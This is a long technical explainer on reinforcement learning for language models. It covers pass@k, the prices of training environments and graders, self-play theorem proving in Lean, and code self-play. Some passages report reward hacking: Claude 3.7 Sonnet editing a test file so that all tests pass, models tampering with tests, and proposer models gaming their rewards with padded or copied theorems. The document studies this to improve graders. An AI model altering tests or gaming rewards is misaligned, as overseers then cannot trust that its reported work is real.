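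Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Across several model families, training algorithms and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models outperformed the base models at small $k$ but did worse at large $k$. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend what a model could solve. This fits the entropy table, where a demonstration carries the most information on problems that the model almost never solves.

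The main reply is that the training runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a run of about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It used a mix of reasoning tasks and measures to keep the model's answers varied, and its developers report solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Epoch AI also argues that scaling up reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute, such as many of the software tasks used by the evaluation organisation METR. Comparisons between successive commercial models are weaker evidence than a controlled run, because the models differ in more than their reinforcement learning.

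In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning (RL) can give a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when the training tasks are ordered in a curriculum. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes RL's contribution as a few decisions that the base model would not make.

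Part of the disagreement comes from using pass@k as the measure. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 64% of them right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@k on such problems therefore partly measures luck, and a model that has stopped guessing will look less capable. Proofs, and programs that must pass many tests, are harder to get right by accident.

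A claim that an ability is already in the base model should also state how often the model succeeds. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a sense it can already produce any proof. But at a solve rate of one in a billion, finding one success would take about a billion attempts on average, which is impractical for any developer. Raising that rate to one in ten would in practice give the model a new ability. The crossing that Yue and colleagues observed shows that their training runs did not, on balance, do this, but it doesn't show that RLVR is unable to.

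RLVR could indirectly teach a model to solve problems that it never solves at first. Such a problem produces no update, but practice on easier ones may raise the model's solve rate until a group of attempts contains a success. The model can then learn from that problem too, and the process can repeat with harder ones. This would explain why a long run on varied tasks might expand what a model can solve when a short run on a fixed set does not. The process requires a steady supply of problems just beyond what the model can do reliably, each with an answer that a verifier can check.

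## Training environments: what developers pay for tasks and graders

Developers can reward a model for solving a math problem by checking its answer against a stored one. Repairing software or preparing an expense report takes many actions, so the model also needs somewhere to act. Developers therefore build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates in early 2026, consider creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck. They cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

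### One coding task

Suppose a program for handling dates wrongly rejects 29 February. A user reports the fault on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a programmer submits a fix with three new tests. A developer can turn this episode of ordinary work into a training task with four parts:

- a container, which is an isolated software setup, holding the code as it was just before the fix
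- an instruction, such as the text of the user's report
- tools for reading files, editing them and running commands
- a grader that runs the tests once the model has finished

The model earns 1 if the three new tests pass and every test that passed before still does. Otherwise it earns 0.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks, automates this. It started with 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 code repositories. A filter kept those that programmers had accepted, that described the problem well enough and that included tests. A language model then worked out how to install each program, and the pipeline ran the tests with and without the fix. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

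Such tasks are cheap because programmers had already described the fault, fixed it and written the tests. Most office work leaves no comparable record. Software engineers first have to build a working imitation of a program such as Slack or Excel. Accountants, doctors or lawyers then choose the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score an attempt. If no exact check exists, they may write a rubric, a list of criteria that another model applies. Other people have to check the specialists' work.

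### What environments and tasks cost

Barber and Denain talked to nine people and received written answers from nine more. The interviewees worked at companies that sell environments, at leading AI developers and at newer AI companies. Prices varied widely:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
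| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who also report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If a $20,000 copy is used for 300 tasks, it adds about $67 to the cost of each, so most of the money goes on the tasks and their graders. A $300,000 copy adds $1,000 per task.

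Two founders of environment companies said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence. Developers who buy exclusive rights are therefore paying partly to keep tasks from competitors, which adds nothing to what their models learn.

### Why buyers care most about the grader

The interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a leading requirement. In the date example, a model might look up the fix online, find it in the later history of the code, or change the tests. Patel and Kourabi (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that an outside evaluator caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, editing a test file so that every test passed.

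A faulty grader can make training counterproductive. Suppose a model attempts the date task 16 times, fixing the program once and tampering with the tests three times. All four attempts receive a reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73, and the update reinforces three cases of cheating and one real repair. One founder said that making a task robust takes "many many iterations".

A repair can also pass the tests but be poorly designed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes a grader that compares a model's successful attempts and rewards the better ones. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the compute cost of reinforcement learning for the larger of the report's two models.

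The task must also have the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a solve rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. One interviewee suggested replacing a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, which would require a steady supply of new tasks.

Quality tends to fall as that supply grows, because supervision is harder to expand than the workforce. One founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher described having to make sure that contractors had verified their tasks and weren't getting a language model to write them. Another said that many website copies were too buggy to be useful. Some faults go unnoticed until a model exploits them, so inspecting a task before training may not be enough.

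### How many tasks developers use, and who makes them

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes an unusually detailed count of the tasks used to train a model to work with tools:

| Type of work | Tasks | Environment | Source of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated automatically |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
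| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Generated automatically | Generated automatically |

Of the 85,267 tasks, 64% had automatically generated instructions, but only 5% had automatically generated environments. To build those environments, a DeepSeek agent filled a database with information about places such as hotels and restaurants, and wrote tools for searching it. It then wrote a task, a solution and a program to check solutions, and made the task harder in stages. One task asks for a three-day itinerary with no repeated places and a budget that depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan requires searching many combinations, but a program can easily check whether a proposed plan is valid.

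DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. This filter removes impossible tasks, but also possible ones that are still too hard for the model. It can't guarantee that the grader is right. The same agent wrote the task, the solution and the checking program, so one misunderstanding could affect all three.

Other developers have automated much of the work too. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages, which an automated pipeline built from real faults and fixes. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments for tasks such as shopping and travel, partly because handmade environments are hard to produce in large numbers. The pipeline described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also automates quality control. One agent builds the environment,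 several others attempt the task, and another inspects the results for errors and opportunities for reward hacking.

According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), technical reports on Kimi K2, MiniMax M2 and Qwen3 also show that generated data forms the core of this kind of training. But the developers have not released the data or described in detail how they made it, so outsiders can't tell how much human checking it needed. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, which supplies expert contractors, also sells to the developers of Kimi and GLM. Automatic generation may therefore supplement bought tasks without replacing them.

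### The price of a task and the compute spent on it

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a developer spends on each task. They assumed 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, a price of $15 per million tokens, and five uses of the task in different training runs:

$$64\times100{,}000\times\frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000}\times5=\$480$$

They expected attempts to grow to 500,000 tokens within about a year, which would raise the cost to $2,400. That figure was a forecast made in August 2025, but Barber and Denain quote it as the current cost.

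Xiaomi's later figures suggest a lower cost for at least one developer. Each step of MiMo-V2.6's training used 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, one use of a task would cost $26 to $36, and five uses $130 to $180. Xiaomi probably paid less, since $15 was the retail price of output from a different model, Grok 4.

A task that costs $200 to $2,000 is therefore in roughly the same price range as the compute used to train on it, and may well cost more. Erdil and colleagues argue that this makes sense because tasks and compute are complements. If a developer spends $2,400 on compute for a task, paying $500 for the task instead of $100 raises the total cost by only 16%. The better task is worth buying if it makes the training more than 16% more useful. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks and would benefit if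 developers accepted this argument, but the argument applies to any buyer whose compute is expensive.

The same logic limits what we can infer about scarcity from the ratio. As compute per task becomes more expensive, developers have reason to pay more for each task, even if tasks are no harder to find. And if developers divide their budgets well, the last dollar spent on tasks improves a model about as much as the last dollar spent on compute, whatever the totals. The prices show that good tasks are expensive to make and valuable to buyers, but not that they are scarcer than compute.

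If buyers wanted more tasks at the current price and couldn't get them, that would be better evidence of a shortage. One founder said that the only thing limiting the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks of the required quality. This is consistent with a shortage, but it is a single statement from a seller. Finding out what would happen if the supply doubled requires experiments rather than price data, because the extra tasks might teach new skills or repeat old ones.

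### What happens when developers add environments

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues' *RLVE* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that tasks can limit reinforcement learning. They built 400 environments by hand, each a program that can generate any number of problems and check the answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, which gets longer once the model is right at least 90% of the time. Unlike fixed problems, these therefore don't become too easy as the model improves.

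The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on its original tasks. Training in the new environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing on the original tasks with more than three times as much compute. New tasks therefore helped far more than extra compute at that stage, though the new environments' adjustable difficulty may account for part of the gain. In separate tests, training in more environments consistently improved the model's results in 50 environments it had not seen.

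*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for puzzles and games that the model sees as images. With the total number of training samples fixed at 7,680, performance did not rise steadily with the number of environments. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on all 170 available environments solved 17.6% of single-turn tasks in 30 unfamiliar environments. Trained instead on 30 environments chosen to cover different skills with little overlap or conflict, it solved 21.0%. Training on another 30, sampled evenly across the usual categories, gave 17.9%.

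When the total amount of training is fixed, adding environments leaves less practice in each. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 256 samples per environment, so that compute grew with the number of environments. Success in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. These rates are much higher than those in the first comparison, so only comparisons within each experiment are informative. They found that updates from different environments often pushed the model's parameters in opposing directions. The problem may be largely specific to images. In a test with six environments, training on all of them together gave results 10.7% worse than training a separate model on each, but only 1.3% worse when text replaced the images.

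Adding environments can therefore help a lot, make little difference or do harm, depending on what they teach and how well they fit together. Few studies test this, partly because of the cost. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports a modest gain from using 80 environments instead of 10, with 3,000 recorded attempts at computer tasks in each case. But its researchers trained the model to imitate them, because repeating the comparison with reinforcement learning would have been too expensive.

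### The case that compute is still the main limit

Developers' reports often emphasise compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes its gains in reasoning to a reinforcement-learning budget that had grown to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, and suggests that a larger budget would improve reasoning further. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, and the model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose steadily with spending, from 58.4 to 72.6. Kourabi and Patel argue that OpenAI improved its flagship models for 18 months by expanding post-training and reinforcement-learning compute, without changing the base model.

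Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, far more than the $1 billion Anthropic had discussed spending on environments. But the $19 billion also covers pre-training and experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence of how spending on reinforcement learning is split between compute and environments.

A longer run may also give the model more tasks to practise on, so rising curves don't show that compute was the only limit. An earlier Xiaomi report, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), attributes improvement in coding to both a growing supply of tasks and more compute. The curves that Khatri and colleagues measured with a fixed set of problems eventually flattened. Safety concerns have also limited training. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, Axios reported in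 August, and paused training of its most capable models in September, according to the Associated Press.

With enough compute, developers can also produce and filter many more candidate tasks, though each one still needs a grader that rewards only real solutions. Patel and Kourabi note that one stage of Qwen3's training used fewer than 4,000 questions and answers, but that finding questions of the right difficulty takes a lot of filtering and repeated attempts by the model. DeepSeek used its own models to build environments and test whether their tasks were solvable.

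## Theorem proving in Lean: self-play with a proof checker

Most training environments need their own grader, and a fault in any grader can teach a model to cheat. In formal mathematics, one program can grade every problem. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. The same checker can reliably grade proofs of any new theorem a proposer writes in Lean, so self-play on problems should work better here than almost anywhere else.

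### What Lean checks

A Lean theorem has premises and a conclusion. A simple one states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. To prove a theorem, the user applies tactics, which are commands that change the list of goals still to prove. The tactics build a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's kernel then checks that every step is valid.

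The proof checker leaves little room for cheating. Lean lets users fill a gap in an unfinished proof with the word "sorry", so a training program has to reject proofs that contain it. DeepMind's prover, AlphaProof, also runs each finished proof through the standard Lean program and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its writer intended. If someone translating a problem into Lean accidentally includes two contradictory premises, Lean will accept a proof, because anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel also cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving.

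Lean's reward is exact but sparse. A proof with one missing step gets no reward, just like gibberish. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019), an early proposal for self-play in theorem proving, gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose two versions of a prover compete to prove the conjecture and 100 known theorems. Their results on the known theorems can show which version is better, but both will always fail on the conjecture, so it never affects the comparison. Progress stops once the prover can prove all 100 known theorems. The paper suggests also scoring provers on smaller goals that other versions have proved during their searches.

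### AlphaProof's 80 million problems

Self-play in Go can generate every position it needs from an empty board, but mathematics has no such starting point, so a prover needs a large supply of theorems to attempt. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind created that supply for AlphaProof. People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate ordinary-language problems into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. The translator's training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand.

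Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator got 60% right overall but only a third of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof could still learn from mistranslated problems because it tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. A mistranslated problem may be false, but disproving it is still a valid exercise.

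AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a tree search like AlphaZero's, using the remaining goals in place of the board position and tactics in place of moves. The network first learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, each tactic received a reward of −1, so shorter proofs scored higher. If a tactic split a goal into two parts that needed 3 and 7 more tactics, the value was −7 for the longer branch, rather than −10 for the sum. This favored dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty. The reward was still sparse, because AlphaProof learned only from complete proofs and disproofs.

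The training program gave priority to new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It gave lower priority to problems that AlphaProof always solved or repeatedly failed to solve. If an attempt failed, the program allowed more search on the next attempt.

Even with a perfect grader, DeepMind used more compute to translate problems into training tasks (about 100,000 TPU-days over the project) than to run the main reinforcement learning (about 80,000).

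### Training on variants of one problem

When search alone could not solve a problem, Hubert and colleagues added a second round of training. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, using 791 example pairs of problems and variants. The program then used promising variants to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, which produced hundreds of thousands of distinct variants for each problem. AlphaProof trained on these and on the original problem, so that solving easier variants could help it find a first proof of the original.

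The table shows results on past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

| Method | Compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

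Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants solved problems that more search could not. The table isn't enough to establish this, because the largest training runs used 1,000 times as much compute as the largest searches. Between the first two rows, search gained about 4 percentage points on the IMO problems for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, another thousandfold increase would have added about 12 points, while training on variants added 15. The gains from search might have shrunk well before then, but only a search of that size could show whether they do.

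AlphaProof also attempted the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 IMO, which experts had translated into Lean by hand. It proved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. AlphaProof and DeepMind's separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

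### Letting the proposer learn

Unlike the model that wrote AlphaProof's variants, the proposer in Dong and Ma's *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover, 2025) learns from the results. It writes new theorems based on ones the solver has already proved. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the new theorems should be just beyond the solver's current ability. The solver attempts both the new theorems and the original collection, then trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. Researchers call this alternation between finding proofs and training on them expert iteration.

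After generating 51.3 billion tokens, the system had proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection. The previous best result was 13.1%, from expert iteration without self-play. The gap may partly reflect other differences between the systems, such as the amount of compute. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) points out that the proposer tends to concentrate on a few topics even when it starts from varied theorems, and that the constantly changing mix of problems can make training unstable.

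*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) represents theorems as points in a graph, with links between neighbours. One kind of proposer takes random steps from known theorems to their neighbours, and the paper's first result assumes that these steps connect the graph well enough. The graph also helps explain why, in practice, a proposer that starts from proved theorems can take many steps without getting any closer to a particular theorem that the solver still can't prove.

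### Self-Guided Self-Play, step by step

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had their proposer start from the unsolved theorems instead. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained extensively on Lean. One copy is the solver, another is the proposer, and the third is a guide that grades the proposer's theorems and does not learn during self-play.

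The researchers chose 3,323 target theorems. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
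4. The guide scores the new theorems, and the proposer trains on a reward that combines these scores with the solver's results.

The proposer's reward for a new theorem is

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If the solver's solve rate on the theorem is $s$, then $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$, which favours difficult theorems. It is zero if the solver never succeeded, or if $s$ is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide's score is

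$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max(0,\;r+(2-c)+(1-d))$$

Here $r$ is the theorem's relevance to the target, from 0 to 5, and $c$ is the complexity of its conclusion, from 0 to 4. The number $d$ is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if it doesn't. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of its eight attempts, so $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75. The guide gives the theorem a relevance of 4 and a complexity of 1, and finds no unnecessary premises, so $R_{\text{guide}}$ is $4+1+1=6$ and the reward is $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$. A second theorem joins several unrelated claims with "or", and the solver proves it in only one of eight attempts. Its $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.875, but the guide gives it a complexity of 3, so its reward is zero. Without the guide, the second theorem would have received a higher reward than the first.

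Lean gives the solver an exact reward, but the proposer's reward is only an estimate because Lean can't measure whether a theorem will help the solver learn.

Checking proofs also takes more computation than determining the winner of a Go game. Bailey and colleagues used up to 64 GPUs to generate text and up to 128 separate jobs, each with 33 CPU threads, to check proofs.

### Results on the 3,323 theorems

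As a baseline, the researchers trained the same solver on the targets alone, using the best of three reinforcement-learning methods after tuning each one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, of the kind Khatri and colleagues used, to the share of targets each system had proved at least once during training. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, which was 7% above the baseline's. SGS passed the baseline's ceiling after fewer than 80 of its roughly 200 rounds.

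The baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million attempts. SGS proved almost 10% of these, or about 130, within 8 million attempts. This comparison favours SGS because it had twice as many attempts and because the researchers selected these theorems after the baseline had failed on them, which makes the baseline's score zero by definition. A second run of the baseline would probably have proved some of them too. The fitted ceilings are a fairer comparison because they count every target.

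Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 theorems that SGS proved. As the solver got closer to proving one of these theorems, it trained on more of the easier theorems that the proposer had written for that one. We would expect this if the easier theorems served as stepping stones, but it could also happen if the solver was improving at that type of problem for other reasons.

SGS also eventually outperformed Dong and Ma's method on the same targets, although it took about 1 million generations to catch up.

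### A 7B model against a 671B model

After 6.3 million generations, the model trained with SGS had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost 100 times larger. But the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, or 13,292 in total. The smaller model had more than 470 times as many generations, including those for the proposer's theorems. It also trained on the targets, and a theorem counted as solved if the model had proved it at any point during the run.

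The result shows that a small model can outperform a much larger one that is run only briefly, if the small model trains long enough on the same theorems. It doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover. Testing that would require giving both models the same amount of compute, or comparing them on theorems that neither had trained on.

### What happens without the guide or the targets

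Bailey and colleagues removed parts of SGS to see which of them mattered:

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer does not learn | Better than the baseline, worse than the version with no guide |
| No target theorems in the prompt, no guide | No better than the baseline |

Without the guide, the proposer learned to exploit its reward. After about 4 million generations, it began to produce many more theorems that the solver could prove, but these did not help the solver prove the targets. Over 80% of them had conclusions of clauses joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Adding clauses makes a theorem harder to prove without requiring any new mathematics. Lean checked proofs correctly throughout, but this did not prevent the collapse.

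The guide clearly kept the theorems simpler, but its effect on the solver is less certain. The two ceilings differ by 1.6 percentage points. When the researchers refitted the SGS curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If both ceilings vary independently by about that much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap itself. SGS led throughout training, but this adds little evidence because the measure is cumulative and an early lead tends to last.

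Showing the proposer the target theorems made a larger difference. Of the two versions without a guide, the one that showed the proposer the targets did much better than the baseline, while the one that didn't did no better than the baseline. A proposer that aimed only for the right difficulty found plenty of hard theorems, but they were useless for proving the targets. *GASP* (2026) makes a similar case in programming, where it steers self-play with real questions that are hard for the model.

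Keeping the proposer fixed, as in AlphaProof, caused a different problem. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the proposer could write, leaving fewer and fewer useful ones.

The solver must also keep producing varied proofs. When the researchers trained it with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its attempts at each problem became almost identical, so it tended to solve a theorem every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case. SGS with CISPO did no better than CISPO without self-play.

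### The outside help that remains

SGS generated its own practice theorems, but people and other models supplied much of what it needed. The targets came mainly from NuminaMath, a collection of problems written by people, from grade school to university level, which other researchers had translated into Lean automatically. Bailey and colleagues used two existing provers to remove theorems that were too easy, and one of the provers also identified false statements by proving their negations. They randomly sampled 5,000 of the remaining theorems and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, discard 1,677 that it judged impossible. Their instructions to GPT-5 mini allowed theorems with contradictory premises, so some of the targets may be mistranslations that are easy to prove.

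Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote 2,048 examples to teach the guide to answer in the right format. Before this training, the guide used that format only 54.7% of the time.

The guide's standards also came from people. The researchers ran a long trial, read the proposer's theorems, looked for flaws and changed the guide's prompt to penalise them. The word "self-guidance" is therefore a little misleading, because a copy of the model did the grading but people decided which flaws it should look for. In a longer run, the proposer's theorems might develop a flaw that the prompt does not cover. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a guide that also learns, for example from which theorems led the solver to prove a target.

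### Other ways to get a first success

Researchers have also tried to make unsolved problems easier without asking a model to invent new ones. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the opening of a known solution, just long enough for it to succeed once. The model writes the rest itself and learns from the result instead of copying the solution. Half of its training problems include such an opening. Over time, the model also learns to solve, without help, problems that it could not solve with ordinary reinforcement learning. Salimans and Chen used a similar idea in Montezuma's Revenge, starting the learner near the end of a recorded success.

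*AutoScaffold* (2026) describes a teacher model that adjusts how much of the solution a student model sees. In one run, the teacher raised the amount from 25% to 45% or 50% on problems where every attempt had failed. When the student next attempted these problems, it solved about 55% to 60% of them at least once. It would probably have solved some of them on a second round of attempts anyway, so the longer hints may not account for the whole improvement. The teacher also reduces hints on problems that the student usually solves, and it tests the student without hints on 200 other problems to check that it isn't becoming dependent on them.

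Both methods need a known solution, which rules them out for a theorem that nobody has proved. SOAR, which Sundaram and colleagues proposed in 2026, has a proposer write practice problems instead. As *CompassPlay* (2026) explains, SOAR trains a temporary copy of the solver on a group of these problems and then tests the copy on a separate set of hard problems. The reward for the group $X$ is

$$R(X)=\text{Acc}(\theta'_X,Q)-\text{Acc}(\theta,Q)$$

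where $Q$ is the set of hard problems, $\theta$ is the current solver and $\theta'_X$ is the copy after training on $X$. If accuracy rises from 2% to 5%, every problem in the group earns 0.03.

This reward measures what the proposer is supposed to achieve, so it should be harder to exploit than a reward for difficulty. It also takes a lot of compute and is imprecise. In the version of SOAR that *CompassPlay* built for comparison, each step needed 16 short training runs. These produced only two to four different rewards for 256 problems, so useful and useless problems in the same group received the same reward.

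### Rewarding the direction of learning

*CompassPlay* introduces an estimate of a problem's value that takes less compute. It calculates the gradient for a new theorem's proof without updating the solver, then compares its direction with that of the gradient for a reference proof. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

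The Lean experiments used SGS's 3,323 targets, but the proposer started from a seed, a theorem that the solver had already proved. The seed's proof served as the reference. The proposer could easily earn a high reward by copying the seed, because a copy has the same proof and therefore the same gradient, so the cosine is close to 1. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies of their seeds. In a check at round 39, 77.5% were exact copies apart from the names. Lean accepted the copies' proofs, but the copies gave the solver almost nothing new to learn.

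To prevent copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by a measure of novelty:

$$R=\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}})\times(1-J)$$

Here $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the two gradients, and $J$ is the overlap between the new theorem's wording and the seed's, from 0 for no shared tokens to 1 for complete overlap. A theorem with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.95 earns 0.045, while one with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.30. From round 60 on, near-copies made up less than 0.5% of the theorems. In CompassPlay's programming experiments, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so the researchers did not use a novelty factor.

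The table compares each reward with one based only on difficulty. The lead is the average over rounds 15 to 115.

| Proposer's reward | Lead in targets proved |
|---|---|
| Gradient direction only | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | −7.9 |
| Gradient direction and novelty | +13.6 |

With both factors, CompassPlay proved as many targets in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). But by round 150 it had proved only 2,031 targets to the difficulty reward's 2,010, so its last 57 rounds added only about 21. When progress is that slow, a lead of a few targets saves many rounds. The researchers ran each method only once, so chance could account for much of the 40% difference.

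## Programming: self-play with code execution as the judge

A Python interpreter can give self-play exact answers with less work than Lean. Running a program shows what it does, but not whether it does what anybody wanted. Self-play can avoid this problem by limiting its tasks to questions about what a program does, or by starting from a precise statement of what the program should do.

### Three kinds of question about a program

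Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming tasks that the model wrote itself. Each task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The training system can use programs like this for three kinds of task:

- **Predict the output.** The solver sees the program and [1, 2, 3], and must answer 12.
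- **Find an input.** The solver sees the program and 12. Any list that produces 12 is right, so [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- **Write the program.** The solver sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and must write a program that also works on the hidden half.

One model acts as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. For the first two kinds of task, the proposer receives some earlier tasks and writes a different program and an input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the proposer doesn't have to produce the answer itself. For the third kind, the proposer receives an existing program and writes new inputs and the description.

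A filter then selects which self-made tasks the solver may train on. Each task's program must run without an error, avoid a list of unsafe packages and return the same output twice. Two runs are a fairly weak test of consistency, since a program that returns one result 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would pass this check 82% of the time.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer. If its solve rate on a task is $s$, the proposer earns

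$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so the proposer gains from tasks that are difficult but not impossible. The researchers started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that the model could have started without it.

### The results, and what "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one general and one specialised in code. The table compares them with models that other researchers trained on existing problem sets. The scores are averages over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

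| Starting model | Training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | 57,000 mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| General | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Code | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code | 22,000 coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Code | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The score of 50.4 was the highest in the comparison, 1.8 points above the model trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. But that model started from the general version of Qwen, and when self-play started from the same version, it scored 1.8 points below that model. Self-play clearly did better than the alternatives when all of them started from the code model.

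Training on questions about code produced a surprising 15-point gain in mathematics, but the interpreter's checks may not explain all of it, because Qwen models have also made large gains in mathematics from random rewards. A run with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from the checks. Absolute Zero raised the overall average of Llama-3.1-8B by only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for training on existing mathematics problems. Larger Qwen code models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

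"Zero data" therefore describes only the last stage of training, in which nobody supplied problems or answers. The starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing and code. The results suggest that this earlier training mattered, since the code model began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

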